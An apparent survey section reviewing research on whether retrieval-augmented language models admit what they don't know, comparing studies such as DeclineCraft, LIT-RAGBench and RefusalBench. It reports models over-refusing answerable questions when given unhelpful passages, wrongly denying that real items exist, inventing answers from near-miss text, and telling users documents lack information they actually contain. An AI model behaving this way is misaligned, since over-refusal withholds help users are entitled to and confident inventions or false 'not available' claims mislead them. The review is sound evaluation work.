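### Refusing questions the model could answer

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* documents this over-refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on Chinese-language questions. The researchers first asked the model each question repeatedly without documents to establish what it knew. They then gave it ten passages that did not contain the answer. A search had selected them for their similarity to the question, so they were not obviously out of place.

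Without passages, the model refused to answer 2.7% of all questions and none of those it knew. With ten unhelpful passages, it refused 36.3% of all questions and 35.5% of those it knew. The published rates imply that it also refused about 37% of the questions it did not know, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether it knew the answer. The share of its attempted answers that were correct fell from 41% to 17%.

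The effect reversed when the researchers replaced one of the ten passages with one that contained the answer. The model then refused no questions and got 86% right. It could evidently find a helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones, but when there was none, it often failed to use what it had learned in training.

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, found the same behavior in newer models. Munin lets a research group run an assistant over its own collection of scientific papers. The researchers tested two Qwen models from Alibaba and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI on 199 biology questions whose source papers were all in the collection. In one condition, the model received only the question. In the other, it also received the five abstracts that the search ranked highest and had to answer in a single response. The table gives numbers of questions, converted from the published rates.

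| Model | Setting | Correct | Wrong | Explicit refusal | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Unaided | 67 | 79 | 45 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Five abstracts | 25 | 25 | 149 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Unaided | 77 | 114 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Five abstracts | 42 | 58 | 99 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Unaided | 81 | 87 | 6 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Five abstracts | 20 | 5 | 12 | 162 |

Accuracy fell in all three models, but for different reasons. The Qwen models explicitly refused to answer, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to the models treating the abstracts as authoritative. When the abstracts lacked the requested value, the models treated the value as unavailable, even though they answered some of the same questions from memory without the abstracts.

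By contrast, gpt-oss-20b hardly ever refused. On 162 of the 199 questions, it ended its turn without a final message. The responses had not reached the length limit, and one possible cause is that the model expected tools that this set-up did not provide. A user would have seen no answer or explanation, so these runs should not count as gap disclosures or refusals. Counting empty responses as abstentions would raise the model's abstention rate from 6% to 87%.

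The Qwen models' refusals were reasonable if the abstracts lacked the answer and the models did not know it. But the same models answered 66–70% of the questions correctly and abstained on 25–28% when the researchers let them search repeatedly and read whole papers, without internet access. A user of the simpler system who read "the documents do not contain this" would therefore often have been misled, because the answer was in the full text of a paper the group owned.

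Across these studies, the effect of documents depends loosely on how often a model declined to answer without them. Models that rarely declined, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen3.8 and LLaMA 2, declined much more often with documents, while models that often declined, such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 8B, declined less. One explanation is that, with documents, whether a model answers depends more on whether the text contains the answer than on its general tendency to guess or refuse. A model that usually guesses would then decline more often when passages lack the answer, and one that usually refuses would answer more often when they contain it. The pattern has exceptions, such as Qwen3.6, which declined 23% of questions without documents and 75% with them. The studies also used different prompts and questions, so this remains a conjecture.

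Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Fischer and colleagues conclude that fixed retrieval is worse than none because it lowers accuracy, but it also reduces wrong answers. Adding the abstracts removed 56 wrong answers and 35 correct ones for Qwen3.8, and 54 wrong answers and 42 correct ones for Qwen3.6. Under the score from the previous section, accuracy minus *k* times the error rate, retrieval is better for Qwen3.8 when 56*k* > 35, or *k* > 0.63, and for Qwen3.6 when *k* > 0.78. Retrieval is therefore better for both models at *k* = 1, where a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, but at that penalty neither model with retrieval scores higher than a system that refuses every question.

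## The same model with and without retrieval on questions it should not answer

Two studies from 2026 tested models with and without retrieved documents on questions the models should decline. Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval more than tripled the share of these questions on which models admitted they did not know the answer, while Xie and colleagues found that it slightly reduced that share.

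### Facts missing from the documents

Thakur and colleagues, at Purdue University, gave 27 models DeclineCraft's 700 answerable questions and its 300 questions about things newer than the documents. They ran 13 of the models both with and without thinking, for a total of 40 configurations. They tested each configuration on every question without documents, with five passages from a single search, and with repeated searches. In the last case, the model started with the same five passages and could request up to two more rounds of searching if it judged the passages insufficient.

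One of the unanswerable questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on this armor until July 2025, about four months after the cut-off for DeclineCraft's documents. A search of the older pages finds passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own value. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 points without documents, but replied that it did not have the answer when given the passages. Gemma 4 31B, also given passages, replied the same way and noted that the text listed only the other four materials. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, had passages too but replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points, then offered the value for golden armor.

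On average, the configurations admitted 17.1% of the gaps when given no documents, 56.4% after one search and 46.4% after repeated searches. The table shows how much individual models varied.

| Configuration | No documents | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% |
| Command A 111B | 2.0% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 33.0% | 24.7% |
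| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking off | 49.0% | 44.7% | 38.3% |
| Average of all 40 | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

One search raised the rate in 39 of the 40 configurations, and the rise was statistically significant in 38 of them. The rate fell only in Qwen3 30B with thinking off, and the fall was small enough to be chance.

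With one search, the models admitted more gaps while declining fewer of the answerable questions. They attempted 97.3% of the answerable questions, up from 90.6% without documents, and their accuracy on those questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. In 33 configurations, the model both admitted more gaps and attempted more of the answerable questions. Among configurations that attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions, the best admitted 21.0% of the gaps without documents and 83.3% after one search.

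Some of the improvement came from models that stopped denying that the new items existed. The next table divides all responses to the unanswerable questions into three kinds.

| Condition | Admits the gap | Denies that the thing exists | Attempts an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% |
| Repeated searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% |

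Without documents, models denied the question's premise about twice as often as they admitted ignorance. One search raised admissions by 39.3 points, while denials fell by 18.6 points and attempted answers fell by 20.7. The rise is therefore smaller under a lenient scoring rule that counts denials as abstentions, from 49.5% to 70.2%, but it is still statistically significant in 32 of the 40 configurations.

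Thakur and colleagues found no evidence that models without a published training cut-off, such as the Qwen models, had learned the newer facts. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B scored highest on the 300 unanswerable questions, at 19.8%. Its published cut-off is June 2024, before any of the newer pages existed, so the researchers conclude that it guessed from how older parts of the game work. This check could still miss a model that had learned a few of the facts, because its correct answers would look like good guesses.

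DeclineCraft counts these guesses as failures even when they are right. For example, a model might guess that a new copper tool accepts the same enchantment as an iron one. A player might find that useful if the model labeled it as a guess, but neither the documents nor the model's training establishes that the rule for iron tools applies to copper ones.

The gaps in DeclineCraft may also be easier to notice than the one in the leaflet example, because many of the questions name an item that appears nowhere in the documents. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions by their words alone. It scored 0.80 with the item names and 0.57 without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with documents can search them for "copper horse armor" and find nothing, but the leaflet is about the right medicine and leaves out only the child's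 dose.

The results come from one game. Because of cost, the 27 models include many open models and cheaper commercial ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but none of the most capable commercial models of 2026.

### More passages and more searches

DeclineCraft also shows that retrieval helps less as models receive more passages. Thakur and colleagues gave eight models between one and ten passages from a single search. Without passages, these models admitted they didn't know the answer to about 10% of the questions they should not answer. The table gives their average results with passages.

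| Passages | Gaps admitted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

The whole rise in admissions comes from adding the first passage. Each further increase in the number of passages lowers admissions while raising accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose ten passages and might not notice the drop in admissions.

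Repeated searches have a similar but larger effect. Compared with one search, they significantly lowered admissions in 30 of the 40 configurations and significantly raised them in none, while average accuracy hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, it replied that the context did not contain the answer. After more searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, claimed that the Magma Cube was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and listed three sizes.

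Repeated searching also adds passages, which alone could explain the fall. Across 11 models, admissions of not knowing fell from 56.8% with five passages from one search to 51.7% with ten passages from one search and 44.9% with repeated searches. Doubling the passages produced less than half of the total fall. But repeated searches can supply up to 15 passages, so the rest might be due to the additional text, the model's choice of follow-up questions, or the step in which it judged whether the passages were sufficient. In that step, the model is instructed to say what further information to look for, but not whether it should answer the question at all.

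Better searching had a small effect in the same direction. Thakur and colleagues tested query rewriting, in which a model turns the user's question into three short search queries, and reranking, in which another model reorders the results by relevance. With both, the average admission rate across 12 models fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. The admission rate fell in all 12 models, but most of the individual drops were not statistically significant. Keyword search alone, a cruder method, gave a higher admission rate (59.4%) but lower accuracy (65.7%).

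Removing the short scenes that open DeclineCraft's questions also raised average admissions from 50.9% to 57.4%, and admissions rose in all ten models tested. The models attempted almost as many answerable questions as before. A test with short, direct questions may therefore overestimate how often a system will admit that it does not know when users describe their situation first, as a worried parent probably would.

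These results fit Ren and colleagues' earlier finding that models admit ignorance less often when given closely related documents than loosely related ones. Text that matches the question more closely contains more material that a model can mistake for an answer, such as the Magma Cube page.

### Thinking, size and release date

Without documents, 8 of the 13 models that could run with or without reasoning admitted gaps in their knowledge significantly less often when reasoning was on, and none admitted them significantly more often. The average fall was 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's admission rate fell from 45.0% to 6.7%.

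The lost admissions became premise denials slightly more often than they became attempted answers. Across 3,404 pairs of responses to the same question, thinking changed 372 admissions into denials and 51 denials into admissions. If denials count as abstentions, thinking raises the average abstention rate by 1.9 points instead of lowering it. Whether thinking appears harmful therefore depends on how serious it is to tell a user that something doesn't exist when the model cannot know that.

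With one search, thinking raised admissions by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered them by the same amount in the other seven, so the average across all 13 fell by only 0.9 points. The results for some thinking models also cover fewer questions, because Thakur and colleagues excluded responses that reached the length limit without a final answer. In the comparison without documents, this left only 129 of the 300 questions for Qwen3.5 35B.

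Larger models answered more questions correctly but did not clearly admit more gaps. With one search, the correlation between total parameters and accuracy was 0.60 across 20 open models. The correlation with admissions was −0.24, which is not statistically significant. Release date had no significant correlation with admissions either (−0.16 across all 27 models). With so few models, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Newer models scored higher under the lenient rule (a correlation of 0.47) because the newer families deny premises more often.

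### Questions with no good answer anywhere

Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, tested nine models with and without a search tool. Each model decided whether to search and could do so up to ten times per question, whereas the software in DeclineCraft always ran at least one search. Each search returned three short passages from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. Half of the 1,188 questions were the unanswerable ones described earlier, with unknown answers, false premises or missing details.

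In some cases, search led a model to abandon a sound response. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi K2 replied without search that nobody has shown the city existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania that some people have linked to the legend. Another question, about who was playing "when the shooting started", did not name the shooting. Without search, Llama 3.2 3B asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it chose a 2004 attack at a concert in Ohio and named the band.

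Such reversals were less common overall than the headline figures suggest. The researchers report that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%, but both are relative changes. The printed average abstention rate fell by 7 percentage points, from 54.7% without search to 47.7% with it. However, the nine models' printed rates without search average 53.6%, which reduces the fall to 5.9 points.

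Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% without search to 27.5% with it. The 60.8% also appears to be wrong, because every other model's overall rate is the simple average of its rates for the three kinds of question, and for Hermes3-3B that average would be 65.4%. Without this model, average abstention falls only about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%. Leaving out a model after seeing its result can be misleading, but the median, which one extreme result cannot distort, also shows a small fall of 3.1 points across all nine models.

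The next table gives the averages for the other eight models by kind of question.

| Kind of question | Abstention without search | Abstention with search |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing details | 27.1% | 23.2% |
| Average | 52.7% | 50.2% |

Search did not reduce abstention on questions with unknown answers, which of the three kinds of question is the closest to a gap in knowledge. It modestly reduced abstention on the other two kinds, where the problem is in the question itself. Abstention fell in seven of the eight models, which suggests that the effect is real, but all eight answered the same questions and the same judge graded them, so a single flaw in the method could affect every result.

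Models with access to search also don't always use it. Xie and colleagues analyzed six models and found an average of 0.62 searches per correct response, so at least 38% of these responses involved no search. This could make the average effect of search look smaller than its effect on the questions where models used it.

More searching reduced abstention further, as in DeclineCraft. The researchers gave o4-mini OpenAI's own search tool and raised the maximum number of search turns from 0 to 19. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 62.5% to a peak at around seven searches and then levelled off. With search on, raising the reasoning setting from low to high made little difference to abstention, which went from 46.6% to 45.4%.

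The source of the documents affected abstention more than the amount of reasoning did. Without search, six models abstained on an average of about 52.5% of unanswerable questions. The average fell to 50.2% with the August 2025 Wikipedia, 47.9% with a 2018 copy, and 46.5% with live web search. With a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia, it was 50.1%, about the same as with the newest Wikipedia, although the models searched much more. Live web search may lower abstention the most because the web has a plausible page for almost any question, including questions about fictional places such as Atlantis.

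Retrieved documents rarely indicate that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether each document contained such a signal, for example a statement that the facts are unknown or that the question is based on a mistake. Across five models, 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained one. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when every document for a question contained a signal, and 16–20% of the time when none did.

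This difference is striking, but it doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions. Some web pages are likely to say that a famous problem is unsolved, and a model has probably learned the same thing in training. The researchers also treat every document without a signal as evidence for an answer, although the yes-or-no check they describe would include irrelevant documents in that group. It is also unclear how many questions are in each group, because a caption describes the percentages as shares of the questions, yet they add up to 200%. When the researchers added artificial documents with such signals to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search often failed to retrieve those documents.

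### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models cannot explain the disagreement. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, and one search raised its rate from 17.7% to 73.7% in DeclineCraft, while access to search lowered it from 52.0% to 48.5% in the over-searching study.

Scoring explains part of the difference in size. The judge in the over-searching study counts premise denials as abstentions, while DeclineCraft counts them as failures. Under DeclineCraft's lenient rule, the average without documents becomes 49.5%, close to the 53.6% in the over-searching study. Scoring could therefore account for most of the gap between the two studies' models without documents. But even under the lenient rule, DeclineCraft's average rises by 20.7 points after one search rather than falling.

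The over-searching judge might account for some or all of the small fall in that study. Its instructions generally treat expressions of uncertainty as abstentions, but when a response involves search, a model that expresses doubt and then keeps searching or tries to answer has not abstained. The same hedged answer could therefore count as an abstention without search and as a failure to abstain with it. Xie and colleagues compared the judge with a person on 100 responses but do not report agreement separately for responses with and without search. The size of this effect is therefore unknown, but even a small effect could account for a fall of only 2.5 points.

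DeclineCraft's models start low without retrieval under strict scoring, which gives retrieval more room to raise abstention. But seven of its configurations admitted at least 40% of the gaps without documents. After one search, six of the seven still rose, and their average went from 45.4% to 63.3%. The average for the other 33 rose from about 11% to 55%. The starting level therefore affects the size of the rise but doesn't explain its direction. The over-searching study supports this, since abstention on questions with missing details started at only 27.1% and still fell.

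The number of searches is not the cause either. Both studies found that more searching reduces abstention. Even after repeated searches, the average abstention rate in DeclineCraft was 46.4%, far above the 17.1% without documents. If repeated searching were enough to reverse the effect of retrieval, it should have done so in DeclineCraft too, but only two of the 40 configurations fell below their unaided rates.

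The prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation. Thakur and colleagues told models to refuse when they lacked the answer, both with and without documents, but prescribed different wording for the refusal. A model without documents had to say that it did not know, while a model with documents had to say that the context did not contain the answer. A model may more readily report a gap in a document than one in its own knowledge. Read literally, the prompt with documents also requires a refusal whenever the documents lack the answer, even if the model knows it.

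A smaller test suggests that models did not usually follow this literal reading. The researchers gave nine configurations one passage per question, but only 46% of the answerable questions were paired with the passage they came from. The configurations declined 5–19% of the answerable questions with the usual prompt and 33–78% with a prompt that restricted them to the passage. The literal reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise in DeclineCraft, but neither study tests whether the wording of the refusal sentence contributed to it.

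Xie and colleagues do not print the prompt for their main comparison, so it is unclear how freely their models could abstain. When they added a line warning that a question might be unanswerable, abstention with search rose by ten points, which suggests that the original prompt encouraged abstention less. They did not test the added line on models without search, so its effect on the comparison is unknown.

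The best remaining explanation is the kind of question. In DeclineCraft, an unaided model has no list of the game's items to consult, and copper horse armor sounds as real as iron horse armor. The passages supply a list that doesn't include it, which gives the model a new reason to decline. In a question about the winner of the 2030 World Cup, the future date is already a reason to decline. Documents can add little to that, and in the over-searching study abstention on such questions hardly changed.

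When a question leaves out a detail, retrieved documents can hide the omission. Suppose a parent asks for "the dose of the painkiller" without naming the medicine. A model without retrieval might ask which one. With retrieval, a search would return the leaflet for one painkiller, and the model could give its dose as if the parent had asked about that product. The response about the Ohio concert is a mistake of this kind.

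The differences between the three kinds of question in the over-searching study support this explanation, but they are only a few points. A direct test would give DeclineCraft's questions and those of Xie and colleagues to the same models, with the same prompt, documents and judge. Neither study did this, and the two experiments also differ in other ways, so the explanation based on the kind of question is still an inference.

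## Tests in which the supplied text leaves out the answer

Many tests of whether a model admits what it doesn't know give it reference material every time and vary what the material contains. A researcher might delete the passage with the answer, replace it with one on a similar subject, or insert a contradiction. These tests measure how well the model detects that the material is inadequate. They can't show whether the material made the model more or less likely to admit a gap, because they don't run the same model without any material. They help explain why retrieval has such different effects, since they show what kinds of text a model mistakes for an answer.

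### Removing the relevant documents

The simplest test removes the documents that contain the answer and leaves the rest. For *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues wrote 54 questions about invented companies, products and people. Each question came with at least eight documents, some with the evidence needed to answer it and others that only shared keywords with it. The researchers then made a second version of each question by removing every document with evidence. They also wrote three questions with contradictory documents and three with documents cut off at a crucial point, for a total of 60 questions on which a model should abstain. The prompt told models to answer from the documents and to say when they could not. RGB, a 2024 benchmark that *LIT-RAGBench* cites, included a similar test called "negative rejection".

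The companies do not exist, so no model can know the answers from training. When the supplied text lacks the answer, declining is therefore correct under both the material-only rule and the combined rule, and a confident answer is almost certainly made up. The table shows results for six of the 15 models, first in the original Japanese and then in English translation.

| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should have answered |
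|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0%, 96.7% | 14.8%, 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0%, 93.3% | 3.7%, 9.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 90.0%, 91.7% | 13.0%, 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 88.3% | 0.0%, 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3%, 86.7% | 3.7%, 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0%, 83.3% | 20.4%, 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best abstention score but also the highest rate of over-refusal, or declining answerable questions, at an average of 25.9% across the two languages. In English, it correctly declined 58 of the 60 unanswerable questions, compared with 56 for GPT-5. It also declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions, compared with five for GPT-5. With so few questions, the difference of two on unanswerable questions could easily be chance, but the difference of 15 on answerable questions is much harder to explain by chance.

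Over-refusal can come from a failure to find or work out the answer rather than from caution. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on both measures, and Itai and colleagues suggest that smaller models tend to abstain when they can't work out an answer from the evidence in front of them. When the researchers split long tables into pieces and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to find the right data, and they often abstained even though the pieces together contained the answer. A leaflet with a long dose table could cause the same problem if one passage had the column headings and another had the doses. The model would then wrongly tell the parent that the leaflet does not give the dose.

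All 15 models abstained correctly more often in English than in Japanese, and the difference reached 23 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Most research on whether models admit what they don't know uses English, so models may do this less often in other languages than the results suggest.

### Other flaws in the text

Text can also fail to support an answer without leaving anything out. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on six kinds of flaw. The table illustrates each with the painkiller leaflet.

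| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The leaflet does not give a child's dose. |
| Ambiguity | The leaflet covers two products and gives a dose for "the tablet". |
| Contradiction | One page gives the adult dose as 400 mg and another as 200 mg. |
| False premise | The parent asks why the medicine must not be taken with milk, but the leaflet allows milk. |
| Wrong level of detail | The parent asks how common a side effect is, and the leaflet describes two patients. |
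| Request for an opinion | The parent asks whether this is the nicest painkiller, and the leaflet lists its ingredients. |

The researchers began with 200 questions that leading models had answered correctly. Half came with one Wikipedia passage each, and half came with ten passages each, at most five of them relevant. Four language models then altered the questions or passages by following 176 written recipes, and the researchers kept an alteration only if all four models approved it. This produced 1,600 single-passage questions and 1,506 ten-passage questions. A human expert checked 180 from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-passage questions and 88.3% of the ten-passage questions. UAEval4RAG, a framework that Muhamed and colleagues mention, instead writes new unanswerable questions for any collection of documents a researcher gives it.

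Each flaw comes in three strengths. The two stronger versions make the question unanswerable, but with the mildest the answer can still be worked out, so a model that declines is over-refusing. For example, a leaflet might omit the child's dose but state that a six-year-old takes a quarter of the adult dose.

The prompt told models to use only the supplied material and to decline by giving a code for the flaw they had found. The main measure, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal as correct only if the code is right. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one passage, at 73.0%, but only 36.1% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with ten passages, at 47.4%.

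A model can have a refusal accuracy below 50% and still decline most of the questions it should. With ten passages, GPT-4o's refusal accuracy was 39.9%, but the published rates imply that it declined about 94% of the unanswerable questions and often gave the wrong reason. For a parent, a wrong reason is usually less dangerous than an invented dose, but it can still do harm. If two pages of a leaflet contradict each other about the dose and the assistant says only that the dose is missing, the parent won't know to doubt a figure found on one of those pages.

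GPT-4o attempted only 49 of the 450 questions it should have answered, so its high refusal rate was not a sign of good judgment either. Amazon's Nova Premier attempted 357 of them but also answered 53.7% of the questions it should have declined, compared with roughly 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Models given a single passage also traded one kind of error for the other. GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions but wrongly declined 62.8% of the answerable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to decline 21.5% and wrongly declined 17.8%, and the Claude models fell in between, at about 11% and 32–42%. The two error rates had a correlation of −0.78 across the leading models, so much of the difference between models is in how readily they refuse rather than how well they distinguish good text from bad. The paper elsewhere reports that GPT-4o declined 88.4% of unanswerable questions,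 which is inconsistent with the 4.3%, but it refuses very readily by either figure. Models probably wrongly decline less often in ordinary use, since the researchers had tampered with every question and the prompt listed seven codes for refusing.

Models can also notice that a question is flawed without correctly identifying the flaw. When GPT-4o was given one passage and correctly declined to answer, it named the right flaw only 54.1% of the time. Models often used "missing information" as a catch-all, giving this label in a quarter of their predictions although it was correct for less than a fifth of the questions.

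Missing information is the flaw closest to the knowledge gaps this report covers, and models identified it most easily. With one passage, leading models declined these questions with the correct label 76–98% of the time, but none scored above 31.1% when the passage had the wrong level of detail. The first figure is inflated because models also use "missing information" as a catch-all label. A model that gave every question this label would score 100% on this category without reading anything. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on missing information and less than 52% on every other flaw, so it was overusing the label to some extent.

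The ten-passage results are even weaker evidence of how models handle missing information. Missing information is the problem in only 161 of the 1,056 unanswerable questions in that set, and false premises are the problem in 350, according to the version that Muhamed and colleagues published in March 2026. The score below 50% therefore mostly reflects how well models recognise and name other problems.

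This could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 did so well when Itai and colleagues removed the relevant documents and so badly with ten passages here. Nearly all the unanswerable questions in the first test had no relevant documents left, while the second test often gave the model convincing but flawed passages on the right subject. The two tests also used different questions and prompts, so the kind of flaw may not account for the whole difference.

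The questions in RefusalBench are about real facts, so some of the answers that count as failures may be correct answers from the model's memory. The error rate does not distinguish these from invented answers.

Larger models did not always refuse more accurately. Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy roughly tripled from the 8-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion one, but Qwen 1.5's stayed below 17% at every size. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens (fragments of text) for reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

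A user could not rely on a model's stated confidence to catch the errors. When the researchers asked for a confidence level, models chose the highest one for 73–99% of their responses. At that level, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 40.6%, counting only good answers and refusals with the correct code as right.

### Why closely related text is harder

A near miss is a passage on the same subject as the question that doesn't contain the answer. It causes far more trouble than a random document, which has nothing to do with the question and is easy to dismiss. The painkiller leaflet is a near miss for the question about the child's dose, while a vacuum cleaner manual would be a random document.

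Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed that the difference can be large. They trained T5, an older and smaller kind of language model, on questions paired with either passages that answered them or random passages, for which the correct output was "unanswerable". They then tested it on passages that ChatGPT had written to be relevant but unhelpful.

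One question was which actor plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*. A passage related to the question praised the performance without naming the actor. A passage related to the answer described the actor, Jack Gleeson, walking through Dublin and painting at home, but did not mention the role. A model that answers only from the text should abstain in both cases.

T5 abstained on 98.0% of questions with random passages. The rate fell to 68.1% with passages that mentioned the answer but did not discuss the question, and to 1.1% with passages that discussed the question but did not mention the answer. The model had apparently learned to check whether the passage was on the right subject, not whether it contained an answer. Checking the subject was enough in training because the unhelpful passages there were random.

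The 1.1% result is weak evidence about today's assistants. When Abdumalikov and colleagues added questions with closely related but unhelpful passages to T5's training, it abstained on almost all of the test questions. In the test by Itai and colleagues, the remaining documents also shared keywords with the question, and GPT-5 still abstained at least 90% of the time. The T5 experiment is more useful as a warning about test design, because a system can score 98% with random documents and still fail almost completely with the kind of documents that a search returns.

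Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, found a smaller effect in chat models that had no special training for the task. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages from a search and told it to reply "unanswerable" if the passages did not contain the answer. On questions from Natural Questions where no passage contained the text of the correct answer, Llama 2 7B replied "unanswerable" 2.8% of the time, GPT-4o mini 44.1% and Gemma 7B 52.4%. Gemma also gave this reply to 28.6% of the answerable questions, so its higher score came partly from refusing more often in general.

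The researchers count almost all the other responses as hallucinations, 53.9% for GPT-4o mini. This is probably too high, because the category includes every response that neither contains the correct answer nor uses the word "unanswerable". A model that wrote "the passages do not mention this" would have been counted as making something up, and so would one that gave an answer the passage supports but worded it differently from the answer key.

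A second experiment avoids much of this difficulty. Park and Lee took the questions that a model had correctly called unanswerable and added one more passage that also lacked the answer, either a random passage from another question or a near miss written by a language model. For a question about the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, the near miss described a mathematician who won the first Fields Medal. The table shows how often each model still replied "unanswerable" on Natural Questions.

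| Model | After a random passage | After a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 7B | 69.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 89.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 88.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.9% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 94.1% | 83.2% |

Even a random passage made every model abandon some correct abstentions, perhaps because some of those decisions were borderline and any change in the text could reverse them. The near miss overturned more abstentions in all seven models. In GPT-4o mini, it overturned 15.4% of them, about twice as many as the random passage did. A language model wrote the near misses, while the random passages came from Wikipedia, so differences in style may have contributed. But the direction of the effect agrees with the T5 results and with Ren and colleagues' finding that random documents made every model they tested give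 up more often.

Near misses may mislead models partly because they contain something of the same type as the answer. The answer to a question about a prize-winner is a name, and the passage about the Fields Medal contains one. When the collection lacks the answer, a better search may return more convincing near misses, which would fit the drop in admissions that Thakur and colleagues saw with better searching.

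Familiarity with an answer may also make a model more likely to copy it. In another test, Abdumalikov and colleagues used passages that discussed the question and then mentioned the correct answer without connecting the two. T5 abstained on only 0.4% of these questions and copied the correct answer for 70.7%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, T5 copied the wrong answer less often, at 60.2%.

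They interpret the drop as confirmation bias, a tendency for the model to give an answer it already associates with the question. If so, this bias accounts for only about ten of the 70.7 points. In most cases, T5 copied whatever name or number was in the right place, familiar or not. The experiment measures only the model's output, so it does not show what computation produced this tendency. A much larger chat model may behave differently.

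A model could be less likely to notice that an answer is missing from the text when it already knows the subject. If it has learned that the child's dose of the painkiller is 100 mg, and the leaflet mentions "100 mg" only for something else, such as the weight of an inactive ingredient, the model may treat the figure as confirmation. Its answer would be correct, but the leaflet would not support it, even though a pharmacist who checked would find the number there.

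### Noticing a problem and mentioning it

A model that answers despite a flaw may not have noticed the flaw, or it may be able to recognise it but not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these possibilities for ambiguous questions. They gave 1,000 questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with and without Wikipedia passages. People had labelled 575 of the questions ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

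When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. When asked to answer the same questions, they almost always did, and 80–95% of responses contained only an answer. The models that asked for clarification most often were from the Claude family, and they did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions when given no passages.

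The gap between these results probably overstates how much the models "knew". Many of them called questions ambiguous too often, and without passages several did so for more than half of the clear questions. A model that labelled 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would identify 70% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 used the label too rarely and recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

The instructions also differed. One prompt asked for a judgment about the question and the other asked for an answer, so a model that answered the second was following instructions. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers and so teaches models not to express doubts. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with different training.

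Unlike the others in this section, this experiment compared the same models with and without passages. With passages, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, and the models asked for clarification even less often. They also became better at recognising clear questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at recognising ambiguous ones. The researchers infer that a model takes relevant text as a sign that the question has an answer.

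The fall in requests for clarification is weak evidence of harm, because the rates were already close to zero and fell more on clear questions, which needed no clarification, than on ambiguous ones. The judgments are more worrying, because passages about several films called *Annie* should make it easier to see that the question has more than one answer.

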